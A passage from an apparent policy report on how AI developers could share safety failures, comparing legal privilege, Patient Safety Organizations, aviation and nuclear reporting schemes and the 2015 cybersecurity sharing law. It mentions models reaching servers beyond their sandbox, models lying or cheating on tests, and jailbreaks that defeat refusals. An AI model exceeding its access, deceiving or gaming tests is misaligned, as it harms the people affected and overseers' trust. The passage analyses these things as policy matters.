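The strongest legal privilege is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. Since the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn* decision in 1981, federal courts have applied it to ordinary employees who give the company's lawyers information they need to advise it. The privilege covers what the employee told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who explains a failed test to the legal department may still have to describe that test under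 oath to an opponent's lawyer.

Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is unrelated to patient safety work product, despite the similar name. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because an opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

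Involving a lawyer does not guarantee either protection. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, its outside lawyers hired a security firm to report on the causes. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same one even if it had not expected a lawsuit. Judges also have to review documents to decide whether they are protected. In a December 2025 case described by sunEthics, a website on legal ethics in Florida, an appeals court threw out an order to disclose a state agency's emails because the judge had relied on the author's job instead of reviewing each document.

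The common-interest doctrine is the closest thing in general law to a protected channel between companies. Two parties with separate lawyers can exchange privileged material without waiving the privilege if they share a legal interest, such as defending themselves against the same plaintiff. A shared commercial interest is usually not enough. Courts differ on how imminent a lawsuit must be. New York's highest court held in 2016 that the parties must already be in litigation or reasonably expect it.

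Some courts have also recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would suit a safety investigation best. They reason that organisations will stop examining their own failures honestly if the results can be used against them. In *Francis v. United States*, a 2011 New York federal case that Scott discusses, the judge applied the privilege to reviews of medical care that had not gone to a PSO, but only to documents containing self-examining statements. Few companies could safely rely on it. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit refused to recognise a related privilege for medical peer review in civil rights cases, and Brasher repeated its warning that judge-made privileges "remain disfavored and should not be lightly created".

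### One memo, sent to a rival

Suppose that a model under test reaches a supplier's live server for six minutes because somebody left out a firewall rule. An engineer notices and cuts the connection before any harm is done. The developer's lawyer asks for a memo in order to advise on whether the company must tell the supplier and whether the supplier could sue. The finished memo has three pages:

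- Page one is a timeline taken from the logs.
- Page two explains why the rule was missing and how to check for the same fault.
- Page three is the lawyer's opinion on how strong the supplier's case would be.

Attorney-client privilege probably covers the memo as long as it stays inside the company, because the lawyer asked the engineer to write it as a basis for legal advice. The supplier could still demand the logs and question the engineer.

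Suppose the head of safety emails the whole memo to a counterpart at a rival developer, because page two would be useful there. The company has voluntarily shared a lawyer's advice with an outsider, so it has very likely lost attorney-client privilege, even if the rival signed a non-disclosure agreement. The supplier could then ask for page three and might learn from it exactly where the company's defence is weakest.

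The company might keep work-product protection after sending the email. A company usually loses that protection only by giving the document to an adversary or making it much more likely that an adversary will get it, and sharing it with a rival that has promised secrecy may do neither. Page three would probably qualify for protection in the first place if the company really expected a lawsuit. Page two, which is the most useful to the rival, probably would not, because the company would have needed to find and fix the missing rule in any case. The rival could also become an adversary, for example if the two companies used the same testing contractor and each blamed the other for the contractor's mistake.

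The common-interest doctrine would be little help if the rival had never had such an incident, because a court would probably treat wanting to run safer tests as a practical interest rather than a legal one. The case for privilege would be much stronger if the rival's model had reached the same supplier and the supplier was threatening to sue both companies, especially if their lawyers had agreed on the exchange beforehand. The doctrine is therefore most useful after harm has been done and a claim is likely, and least useful for near misses, where there may be no lawsuit to prepare for.

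A careful lawyer would tell the head of safety to withhold the memo and send a new note containing only the technical check from page two. This should leave the memo's privilege intact, because the facts were never privileged and the note contains none of the legal advice. But the note itself would have no protection, and the supplier could demand it from either company, so the lawyer would want it to be short. One sentence might be enough for a missing firewall rule. But it would leave out most of what a rival needed to know about something like the accidental grading of a model's chain of thought, where the useful part is how the error got past several checks and what it did to the model.

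## Whether Patient Safety Organizations made care safer

Congress kept hospitals' analyses of their errors from injured patients, hoping that hospitals would learn from one another and harm fewer people. Most hospitals that belong to a PSO say it helps them. There is much less evidence that any particular PSO reduced harm, and in 2025 HHS's inspector general concluded that the programme had fallen short nationally.

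### What member hospitals report

The best evidence on how hospitals see PSOs comes from a survey that the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) ran between May and July 2018 for its 2019 report. OIG surveyed a random sample of 600 of the 3,400 general hospitals that treat Medicare patients, and 79% of those still open replied. Of the hospitals that replied, 59% worked with a PSO, and about two-thirds of that group had done so for five years or less.

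Among the members, 97% called the relationship with their PSO valuable. That figure makes the response look a little more favorable than it was, because it combines 52% who found the relationship very valuable with 38% who found it "somewhat" valuable and 8% "slightly". Asked about results, 80% said feedback from their PSO had helped prevent future events, 72% said it had helped them understand causes, and 63% said it had led to a measurable improvement in safety.

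At least 17% of members therefore believed that their PSO had helped prevent harm but did not report a measurable improvement. That is reasonable, because a hospital cannot count injuries that did not happen. One hospital said its PSO had alerted it to a malfunctioning medical device, which it then found on its own wards and dealt with. The alert may well have prevented an injury.

HHS OIG did not verify these answers, so the "measurable" improvements are self-reported. It also asked only current members the questions about value. A hospital that had left a PSO because it was disappointed would count as a non-member, and 67% of non-members gave lack of value as a reason for not joining, although 61% also said they were unfamiliar with the programme. Counting non-members, about 37% of general hospitals reported a measurable improvement from working with a PSO.

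Hospitals seem to value talking to each other more than submitting reports. Nearly half of those that rated their PSO very valuable volunteered that the benefit was learning from other organisations. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding closed case discussions called Safe Tables, because hospitals that hesitate to submit an event "will talk in a protected environment". Of the 56 PSOs that worked with general hospitals, 35 said it was a problem that hospitals did not submit data. If the discussions provide most of the benefit, a PSO could be useful to its members and still have little to pass on to anyone else.

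### Evidence from individual PSOs

In its 2025 brief, HHS OIG credits individual PSOs with improvements at their member hospitals. It supports this with a collection of success stories on AHRQ's website and an article about a PSO for children's hospitals. It also had the National Institutes of Health search the literature for studies of the programme's value, and they found few.

*The Child Health PSO at 10 Years* (Levy, Conrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a Patient Safety Organization (PSO) that collects cases of rare, serious and preventable harm to children. It had 61 member hospitals in 2020. Members send in cases they have already investigated, volunteer safety experts look for patterns, and the PSO issues alerts and runs case discussions. Since 2014 it has also held a weekly call, lasting less than 15 minutes, in which any hospital can warn the others about problems such as a faulty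 device or an issue with a drug. By September 2020, hospitals had shared over 1,800 warnings in more than 340 of these calls.

The PSO aims to eliminate preventable serious harm, but the article does not report whether such harm fell. The organisers had little authority over what member hospitals do, so they measured engagement instead. A hospital counts as highly engaged if it reports at least two cases a year and does two of the following: attends 80% of the case discussions, goes to the annual meeting, or presents a case at least once every three years. The share of highly engaged hospitals was 56% in 2015, 65% in 2017, 49% in 2019 and 53% by September 2020. The target was 100% by the end of 2022.

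Even engagement showed no clear upward trend. The article has no comparison group, and one of its authors worked for the Children's Hospital Association, which owns the PSO. The weekly warnings are probably the best reason to think the PSO prevents some harm, since a hospital that hears about a failing pump elsewhere can check its own the same day. But Levy and colleagues do not say how often hospitals acted on a warning. They leave the adoption of the PSO's tools and the effect of engagement on harm to future studies.

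A sister network, Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety, comes closer to measuring harm. Its members calculate a rate of serious safety events, meaning cases in which staff departed from accepted practice and a patient suffered significant harm or died. *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* (Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman, 2022) notes that member hospitals have reported falls in this rate, but it also gives a reason to be careful with the measure. In 2019, the researchers sent seven short case descriptions to the network's hospitals and asked each hospital how it would classify them, and 82 replied.

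In one case, doctors started a critically ill newborn on a blood pressure drug at three times the typical dose for the condition, though still within the hospital's permitted range, and the baby later had a cardiac arrest. Of the 78 hospitals that assessed this case, 41 saw a departure from accepted practice, and 40 of those classed it as a serious safety event. About half of the hospitals would therefore have counted the case in their rate of serious safety events, while the rest would have left it out or were unsure. Poppy and colleagues had picked cases they knew were difficult, and the hospitals agreed much more on some of the others. Still, a hospital could lower its rate just by becoming more reluctant to call care a departure from accepted practice.

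### Harm in hospitals across the country

HHS OIG concluded in 2025 that the programme had achieved "important successes regionally and within individual health systems" but had not advanced safety nationwide. OIG drew on AHRQ's 2023 survey of PSOs and a small set of interviews. It did not verify everything interviewees said, and it did not compare harm at member and non-member hospitals. Its evidence is fairly strong on whether hospitals across the country are learning from pooled reports, because nobody disputes that few reports reach the national database. Its evidence is weaker on whether PSOs reduced harm. OIG relied on harm having remained common, which it thought "suggests" that the programme was not reaching its potential.

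The harm rates come from two reviews of medical records. In each, nurses screened the records of randomly chosen Medicare patients for signs of harm, and doctors examined the records the nurses flagged. In October 2008, shortly before HHS's rule on PSOs took effect, 27% of the patients suffered harm from their care. In October 2018 the figure was 25% (HHS OIG, *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 2022). About half of the patients harmed in 2018 had a temporary problem that needed treatment. The others had something worse, such as a longer hospital stay, permanent injury or death. The doctors judged 43% of the harm events in 2018 preventable, compared with 44% in 2008.

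A fall from 27% to 25% could easily be chance. The samples contained 780 and 770 patients, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly four percentage points, and the true change could have been anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. There is stronger evidence that the rate was about one in four. A separate study found adverse events in 24% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, according to the Lown Institute's *Despite patient safety efforts, adverse events in hospitals still common, study shows*.

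Other data show a clear improvement. For a study in the medical journal JAMA, researchers searched the records of 244,542 patients treated at 3,156 hospitals between 2010 and 2019 for 21 kinds of adverse event, Healthcare Dive reports. The rate of these events per 1,000 hospital stays fell by 36% among heart attack patients, 31% among heart failure patients, 39% among pneumonia patients and 36% among people having major surgery. Among patients with other conditions, the raw rate stayed at 70 per 1,000 from 2012 to 2019, though it fell slightly after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals.

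Both sets of findings could be right. HHS OIG counted harm of every kind, whereas the JAMA study counted only a fixed list of harms, including infections, falls and pressure sores, which hospitals had spent the decade trying to prevent. If hospitals improved on those and did no better on everything else, the JAMA study would show a large drop in harm and HHS OIG a small one. Medicare's targets were narrow. It cuts payments to hospitals that do badly on a list of hospital-acquired conditions, but that list covered only 5% of the harm events HHS OIG found in 2018.

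The JAMA study's headline results don't show whether PSOs made care safer, even though AHRQ, which oversees PSOs, led and co-funded the research. (UConn Today's *JAMA Study* names Noel Eldridge as the leader of the work at AHRQ.) The results cover all the hospitals together, whether or not they belonged to a PSO, and much else changed in the same years. Medicare stopped paying extra for some hospital-acquired conditions in its 2009 financial year. In 2011 it launched the Partnership for Patients, which aimed to reduce preventable hospital-acquired conditions by 40%, and from 2015 it cut payments by 1% for the worst-performing quarter of hospitals. Hospitals also adopted barcodes for medication and checklists for surgery.

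Some of the improvement began too early for PSOs to have caused it. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, fell by 40% between 2006 and 2015, but the first PSOs did not start work until late 2008. Medicare's managers have cited AHRQ's figures on hospital-acquired conditions as evidence that their own payment policies worked. A PSO could use the same figures to claim that its work made care safer, but it would have no better proof.

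### Why the effect is hard to measure

Hospitals choose whether to join a PSO, so members differ from non-members before the PSO does anything. A hospital that joins may already have a committed safety director and money for new equipment, in which case members would look safer even if PSOs had no effect. Or it may join after an unusually bad year. Its record would probably improve the next year anyway, because such years are rare, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the PSO.

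Comparing a hospital with its own past does not solve this without a control group. If a hospital joined a PSO in 2010 and had cut adverse events among its heart attack patients by 36% by 2019, its improvement would only match the average in the JAMA study. To learn what the PSO contributed, a researcher would need to compare the hospital with similar ones that had not joined, or had not joined yet.

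National harm rates could look flat even if PSOs made care safer, because HHS OIG reviewed too few patients to reliably detect a realistic improvement. About 13% of the Medicare patients in the 2018 review suffered preventable harm. Suppose PSOs prevented harm to one in ten of those patients at member hospitals, which would be a very good result for a safety programme. The harm rate at member hospitals would drop by 1.3 percentage points. Since 59% of hospitals were members, the national rate would drop by only about 0.8 points, if members and non-members treat similar numbers of patients. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a change that small, HHS OIG would have needed to review nearly 50,000 patients in each of the two years, but it reviewed fewer than 800 in each.

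The JAMA study had enough patients to make a comparison worth trying. Researchers could match records like those to the date each hospital joined a PSO, then check whether harm fell faster after joining than at hospitals that had not yet joined. The result would be imperfect because hospitals chose when to join, but it would be much better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

Counting reports is no substitute, because the count depends on both how much harm occurs and how much of it staff record. HHS OIG found that hospitals had recorded only 14% of the harm events in its 2008 sample and at least 35% in its 2018 sample. Applied to 1,000 patients, and assuming one event for each patient harmed, these figures give 38 recorded events in 2008 (14% of 270) and at least 88 in 2018 (35% of 250). Recorded events would have more than doubled, even though harm had probably stayed about the same or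 fallen slightly. Reports to a PSO may increase because its members report more candidly, because it has more members, or because their care has become more dangerous.

### How little reaches the shared pool

Recording has improved, but hospitals are still unaware of much of the harm they do. In 2023 the inspectors went back to the hospitals in the 2018 sample and asked what they had done about each event. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the results for 266 events at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had not captured 49% of the events in any reporting or monitoring system, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Serious events were no more likely to be on record than temporary ones.

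The inspectors had enough information to see what happened after 48 of the 94 events that the hospitals captured. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made changes after 11. State or federal rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, and they had reported five. They had voluntarily reported another seven to outside groups for learning. Hospitals seldom sent such cases to a PSO, although most in the sample said they worked with one and so had a protected place to send them.

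Fear of lawsuits does not seem to explain most of this. Staff said they had not recorded 46% of the missed events because they did not regard them as harm, and 18% because recording them was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. Staff might have been reluctant to tell a federal inspector that they were afraid of being sued. But if they blamed a patient's delirium on old age when a drug had caused it, they would not report it however strong the privilege was.

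Reports are also lost between the PSOs and the Network of Patient Safety Databases. The 2025 brief reports that only three of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals sent the network any data in 2022. No more than 13 contributed in any year from 2010 to 2022. The network received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO told the inspectors that it alone collected 500,000 a year. About 1.08 million Medicare patients left hospital in October 2018. If a quarter of them were harmed, that would be roughly 270,000 people in one month, more than the number of reports the network received in all of 2022, even though it also accepts reports of near misses and unsafe conditions.

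By 2019, 18 PSOs had sent records to the database, but three of them had supplied 87% of the total. A trend in the national figures could therefore reflect a change at one PSO, such as a new member or a new computer system.

### Why the programme fell short

Doubts about the privilege kept some hospitals away from Patient Safety Organizations or made them cautious, but the inspector general's two reports describe other obstacles that would remain even if every court upheld the privilege.

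PSOs do not all describe harm in the same way. In 2018, 31 of the 74 PSOs that answered HHS OIG's survey could not contribute to the national database because they neither accepted reports in the Common Formats nor converted reports into them. The formats did not suit many PSOs. Forty said the formats captured too little information, 31 said they captured too much, and 46 said no format existed for some of what their members reported. For instance, a rehabilitation hospital would want to know whether a patient fell during a physical therapy session, but the form for general hospitals had no place for that.

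Events that do not fit the standard form go into a category called "other". One PSO said that as many as 80% of its reports went there. The Child Health PSO had the same problem with 562 of the 1,347 cases it had analysed by the end of 2019. When its experts sorted those cases again, they found missed diagnoses, poor communication and badly coordinated care. The new categories made the cases more useful to its members, but added another local system that does not match anyone else's. Standard forms help with national counts, but members pay PSOs to help them learn, and tailored forms are useful for that.

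PSOs also have little reason to contribute to the database. Converting reports costs money, and the benefit goes to hospitals everywhere, including those whose PSOs send nothing. In the 2018 survey, 42 of the 74 PSOs said it was unclear what they would gain from submitting data, and 44 said it was unclear what their members would gain. Experts told the inspectors in 2025 that AHRQ's analyses are of limited use to hospitals. AHRQ can't produce better analyses without more and better reports, but PSOs won't send more reports until the analyses are worth having. To break this cycle, HHS OIG recommended in 2019 that AHRQ accept data in other formats. AHRQ declined, though it agreed to encourage participation in other ways.

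Duplicate reporting takes up time that hospitals might otherwise give to a PSO. Many already report to their state, Medicare, accreditors and insurers, and reporting to a PSO does not excuse them from any of this. Of the hospitals outside the programme in 2018, 87% named workload as a reason for not taking part, and about 80% named overlap with state or federal reporting. The reports are often too different to reuse. One PSO's members send Medicare data on patient falls, which Medicare uses to adjust their payments. The PSO needs to know how the falls happened, so its members have to create what one PSO leader called "an entirely different set of data" about the same falls. AHRQ disputes the inspectors' view that the programme is poorly aligned with other safety work, and points out that PSOs helped to develop one of Medicare's newer safety measures.

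HHS OIG thinks newer technology could ease some of these problems. AI could convert reports into the Common Formats automatically, or find patterns in the free text that AHRQ's statistics leave out. The inspectors also suggest a federated system, in which each organisation runs the same query on its own records and sends in only the results. That would remove the need for a common format and reassure hospitals that do not want to send their reports elsewhere. AHRQ agreed that linking the database to other federal ones in this way could be useful but said it lacked the resources. Software would still miss events that nobody at the hospital regarded as harm, unless it also searched medical records.

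Patients might notice some of those events, but the Act gives them no role. Experts told HHS OIG that this was a fundamental flaw that reflected how people thought about safety in 2005. A patient or relative can often say when the confusion started or how many times they asked for help, details that may be missing from the notes. AHRQ's CANDOR toolkit is meant to help hospitals talk to patients after something goes wrong, but four of the five PSOs that HHS OIG interviewed had not made it part of their work. In March 2026, HHS OIG recorded that AHRQ had carried out its recommendations to promote patient involvement and to clarify how the national database protects and uses hospitals' data. Its recommendations on aligning the programme with other safety work and on new technology were still open.

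## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity share failures

US operators of airlines, nuclear plants and computer networks all had ways to share information about their failures before the first Patient Safety Organization opened. Legal privilege matters much less in these arrangements than it does for hospitals, so they help show what else can persuade competitors to share.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their landing clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

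The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the scheme in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Suppose a pilot descends 500 feet below the assigned altitude and reports it. The form has a strip for the pilot's name and phone number so that a NASA analyst can call with questions, which an anonymous form would not allow. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, keeps no copy, and removes other identifying details before the report enters a public database. Removing the name protects the pilot in a way that legal privilege cannot, because no court can make NASA produce a name it no longer has.

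If the FAA learns of the descent from radar and opens a case, the pilot can use the strip to prove that he or she reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

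Pilots who report mistakes to NASA can get immunity from a penalty, but hospitals get no such leniency for reporting to a patient safety organization (PSO). The immunity gives pilots a reason to report even if they have no interest in helping other airlines, and NASA has received well over a million reports. It probably also skews the reports towards mistakes that could lead to a penalty.

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a larger pool, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Airlines contribute staff reports and recordings from ordinary flights, and MITRE, a non-profit research company, holds and analyses the data. An airline might learn that its aircraft approach a certain airport too fast more often than the industry average, but not which competitor does best. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone. Flight recordings also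 capture problems that nobody on board noticed, whereas hospital staff often failed to report harm because they did not recognise it.

Flying became much safer over this period, though, as with hospitals, nobody has isolated the effect of sharing. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. But the death rate had already fallen by around 80% in the decade to 2008, when ASIAS had barely begun, and airlines had also improved their training and cockpit warning systems.

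Pooling data also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

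### Nuclear power

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also followed a near miss elsewhere. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

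In 1979 the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit that they fund. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other companies inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also collects reports of failures and tells members what to do about them.

The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives of all the companies hear them at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see INPO's findings but generally does not publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the commission could withhold INPO reports from a group that had requested them under freedom-of-information law.

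Poor ratings also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the same companies own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A PSO has no comparable leverage over a hospital that ignores its advice.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against every plant. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, US law also requires every reactor owner to contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

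A hypothetical example shows why this gives companies a reason to police each other. Suppose one neglected nuclear plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other companies running reactors $500 million in shutdowns and new rules. The plant costs each of them an expected $5 million a year. Inspections that halve the risk would save each of them $2.5 million a year.

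Each of the 50 companies might hope that the others will pay for the inspections, but the group is small enough that everyone can see who is not contributing, and the chief executives have to keep dealing with each other. Such an arrangement would be much harder to enforce among the thousands of US hospitals. They also have less reason to try, because a heparin overdose at a hospital in Ohio does not harm a hospital in Texas.

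Peer pressure still has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned management in a report to the company's leaders, and the chief executive soon retired.

US reactors run more reliably than they did in the early 1980s, when they produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output. They have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competitive electricity markets later rewarded plants for running steadily. INPO also missed problems, including one at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's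 thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### Cybersecurity

Companies in the same industry often face the same attackers, and they can warn each other through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Banks set up the first in 1999, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* counts at least 28 in the US. A bank might send its centre the address of a server that criminals are using, which the centre passes to other banks without saying who was attacked.

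A bank gives up little commercial advantage by sharing such an address, and it may receive the next warning itself. But members do not benefit equally. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the beneficiary is "absolutely the small hospital or the small company" that cannot afford every security tool.

Before 2015, sharing groups often spent months, and in extreme cases years, debating antitrust and privacy terms, according to Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group (Friedman 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). Congress tried to settle such questions with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act applies to "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe a threat or a weakness, and to measures for defending against them. Companies must remove personal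 information unrelated to the threat.

The Act's antitrust exemption in the U.S. Code lets competitors exchange this material, or help each other deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It does not cover anything else they discuss, and the Code's *Construction and preemption* section excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Two software companies could therefore discuss a flaw in a product they both use, but not the dates on which each plans to release a replacement.

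The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* section also requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the Act allows. The company remains liable for the underlying failure. If a bank loses customers' data and tells other banks how the hackers got in, its customers can sue over the lost data but not over the warning. Under the Act, agreeing to receive warnings does not create a duty to act on them.

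The Act provides weaker protection for privilege. A company that gives an indicator to the federal government does not waive any existing privilege or trade-secret protection, but the Act has no such rule for indicators given to a competitor. This provision would therefore not protect the head of safety who emailed a rival the whole memo about a missing firewall rule. The Act also does not create a new privilege like the one for patient safety work product.

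The indicators the government receives are exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information and state public-records laws. Officials may use them for cybersecurity, to deal with certain serious crimes and threats, and when writing cybersecurity regulations, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. These limits partly address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that companies will say less if a sharing group passes information to a regulator.

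### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and failed to renew it in time. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The next extension ran until 30 September 2026, and a stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December.

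The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but only just. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House leaders introduced another spending bill to extend it on 8 December. Industry groups want an extension through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also restricts government pressure on social media companies. Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

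Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires. It is less clear whether information they shared during the two gaps is protected. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date, but Bureaucracy Times, citing the government's own guidance, treats both gaps as unprotected. Given this uncertainty, a company with a sensitive warning could reasonably have waited to share it.

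### How much companies used it

Automated Indicator Sharing is a free federal system through which the government and outside organisations exchange cyber threat indicators in machine-readable form. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

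The volume of indicators depends on a few contributors. It fell from about 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022 after one federal participant stopped sharing, then recovered to 10.3 million in 2024. A single company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants that year. Three PSOs likewise supply most of the records in the national database of PSO reports.

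These numbers understate the system's reach, because one participant may be an ISAC that passes the indicators to all its members. They also leave out what companies tell each other directly, which the Act protects too but nobody seems to count. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. The GAO did not measure how many attacks this sharing prevented.

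Accounts conflict on how much sharing fell during the first lapse, so it doesn't clearly show how much the legal protection mattered. CyberScoop published a claim that, according to preliminary data, the number of indicators shared through formal channels fell by more than 70%. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, the security chief of the health industry's ISAC said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" either.

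Both could be right if companies cut back on sharing through official systems but kept talking to peers they already trusted. The government was also partly shut down during the first lapse, so a drop in official traffic would not prove that companies feared lawsuits. Daniel thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That fits Schwartz's account of the years before 2015. Legal protection seems to matter most when a group is forming, and less once its members know each other.

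### Would the Act cover AI failures?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically mention AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) determines what an AI developer could share under the Act. A cyber threat indicator can describe a security vulnerability, a way to defeat a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A security control protects a computer system or its information against unauthorised interference with their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definitions therefore cover the safety of computers and data, but not every danger that a computer might create.

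A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If it makes an AI assistant reveal a customer's private files, a description of it is almost certainly an indicator, because the trick defeats a control that protects information. The argument for calling it an indicator is much weaker if it only makes a chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen, because the chatbot's refusal protects people and the computer works as usual either way. A developer could argue that the trick compromises the system's integrity by making it do something its owner forbade. But the definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", and a court might decide that the pathogen question fits that exclusion. A jailbreak for writing malware falls in between, and the argument for including it is stronger if criminals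 are already using it in attacks.

Most results from tests of dangerous capabilities would fall outside the Act. A finding that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, does not concern computer security. If a model can break into a widely used web browser, the developer could share details of the flaw it exploited, because that flaw is a security vulnerability. The model's overall score on a set of hacking tests would be harder to fit under the Act, since it describes what the model might do and not any particular flaw or attack. If the model is unreleased, a rival might also learn something about the developer's competitive plans from the score.

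The Act would cover some misconduct by AI models themselves. Its definition of a threat refers to "an action" on or through a computer system and does not require a human attacker, so OpenAI could probably have shared the flaw that let its models into Hugging Face's servers and the methods the models used. Anthropic could probably have shared Irregular's misconfiguration, because a vulnerability can be a fault in a process or procedure as well as in software.

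But a model that lies to its user or cheats on a test without breaching security would probably not qualify. The accidental grading of a model's chain of thought probably would not qualify either, because it was a training mistake that involved no intrusion and no weakness in a security control. The Act offers little or nothing for lessons like these, which are among the most useful that one developer could give another.

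Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he wanted Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Those additions would help with AI security. To protect the chain-of-thought lesson, Congress would have to go further and extend a law about attacks on computers to cover mistakes in how companies train and test models.

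The table compares these arrangements with PSOs.

| | Recipient | Main protection | Reason to take part | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which does not regulate pilots | Removal of names; limited immunity from penalties | A report can spare a pilot a fine or suspension | Many reports; no measured effect on accidents |
| ASIAS | MITRE, for the FAA and airlines | Pooled data; FAA promise not to punish | Airlines can compare themselves with the industry | Flying is safer, but most of the gain came earlier |
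| INPO | The industry's own inspectors | Reports and ratings kept from the public | Shared risk, peer pressure and insurance costs | Plants run better, but regulation also tightened |
| ISACs and the 2015 Act | Other companies, directly or through a centre, and the government | Antitrust exemption; immunity for sharing; public-records exemption | Early warning of attacks | Few direct users of the federal system; private sharing uncounted |
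| PSOs | Federally listed bodies that hospitals choose | Confidentiality and privilege | Advice, case discussions and legal protection | Members value them; no proven effect on national harm rates |

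## How antitrust law treats safety information shared between competitors

Congress exempted warnings about cyber threats from the antitrust laws in 2015, but many of the lessons AI developers could teach each other fall outside that exemption and are subject to ordinary antitrust law. That law almost certainly allows OpenAI, for example, to tell a rival how its automated graders came to read a model's chain of thought. It targets agreements that weaken competition, and a company can usually explain a safety failure without revealing anything that would weaken competition. But the US antitrust agencies have not confirmed that AI developers may share such information, and they have withdrawn the general guidance that companies used to rely on.

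### What section 1 prohibits

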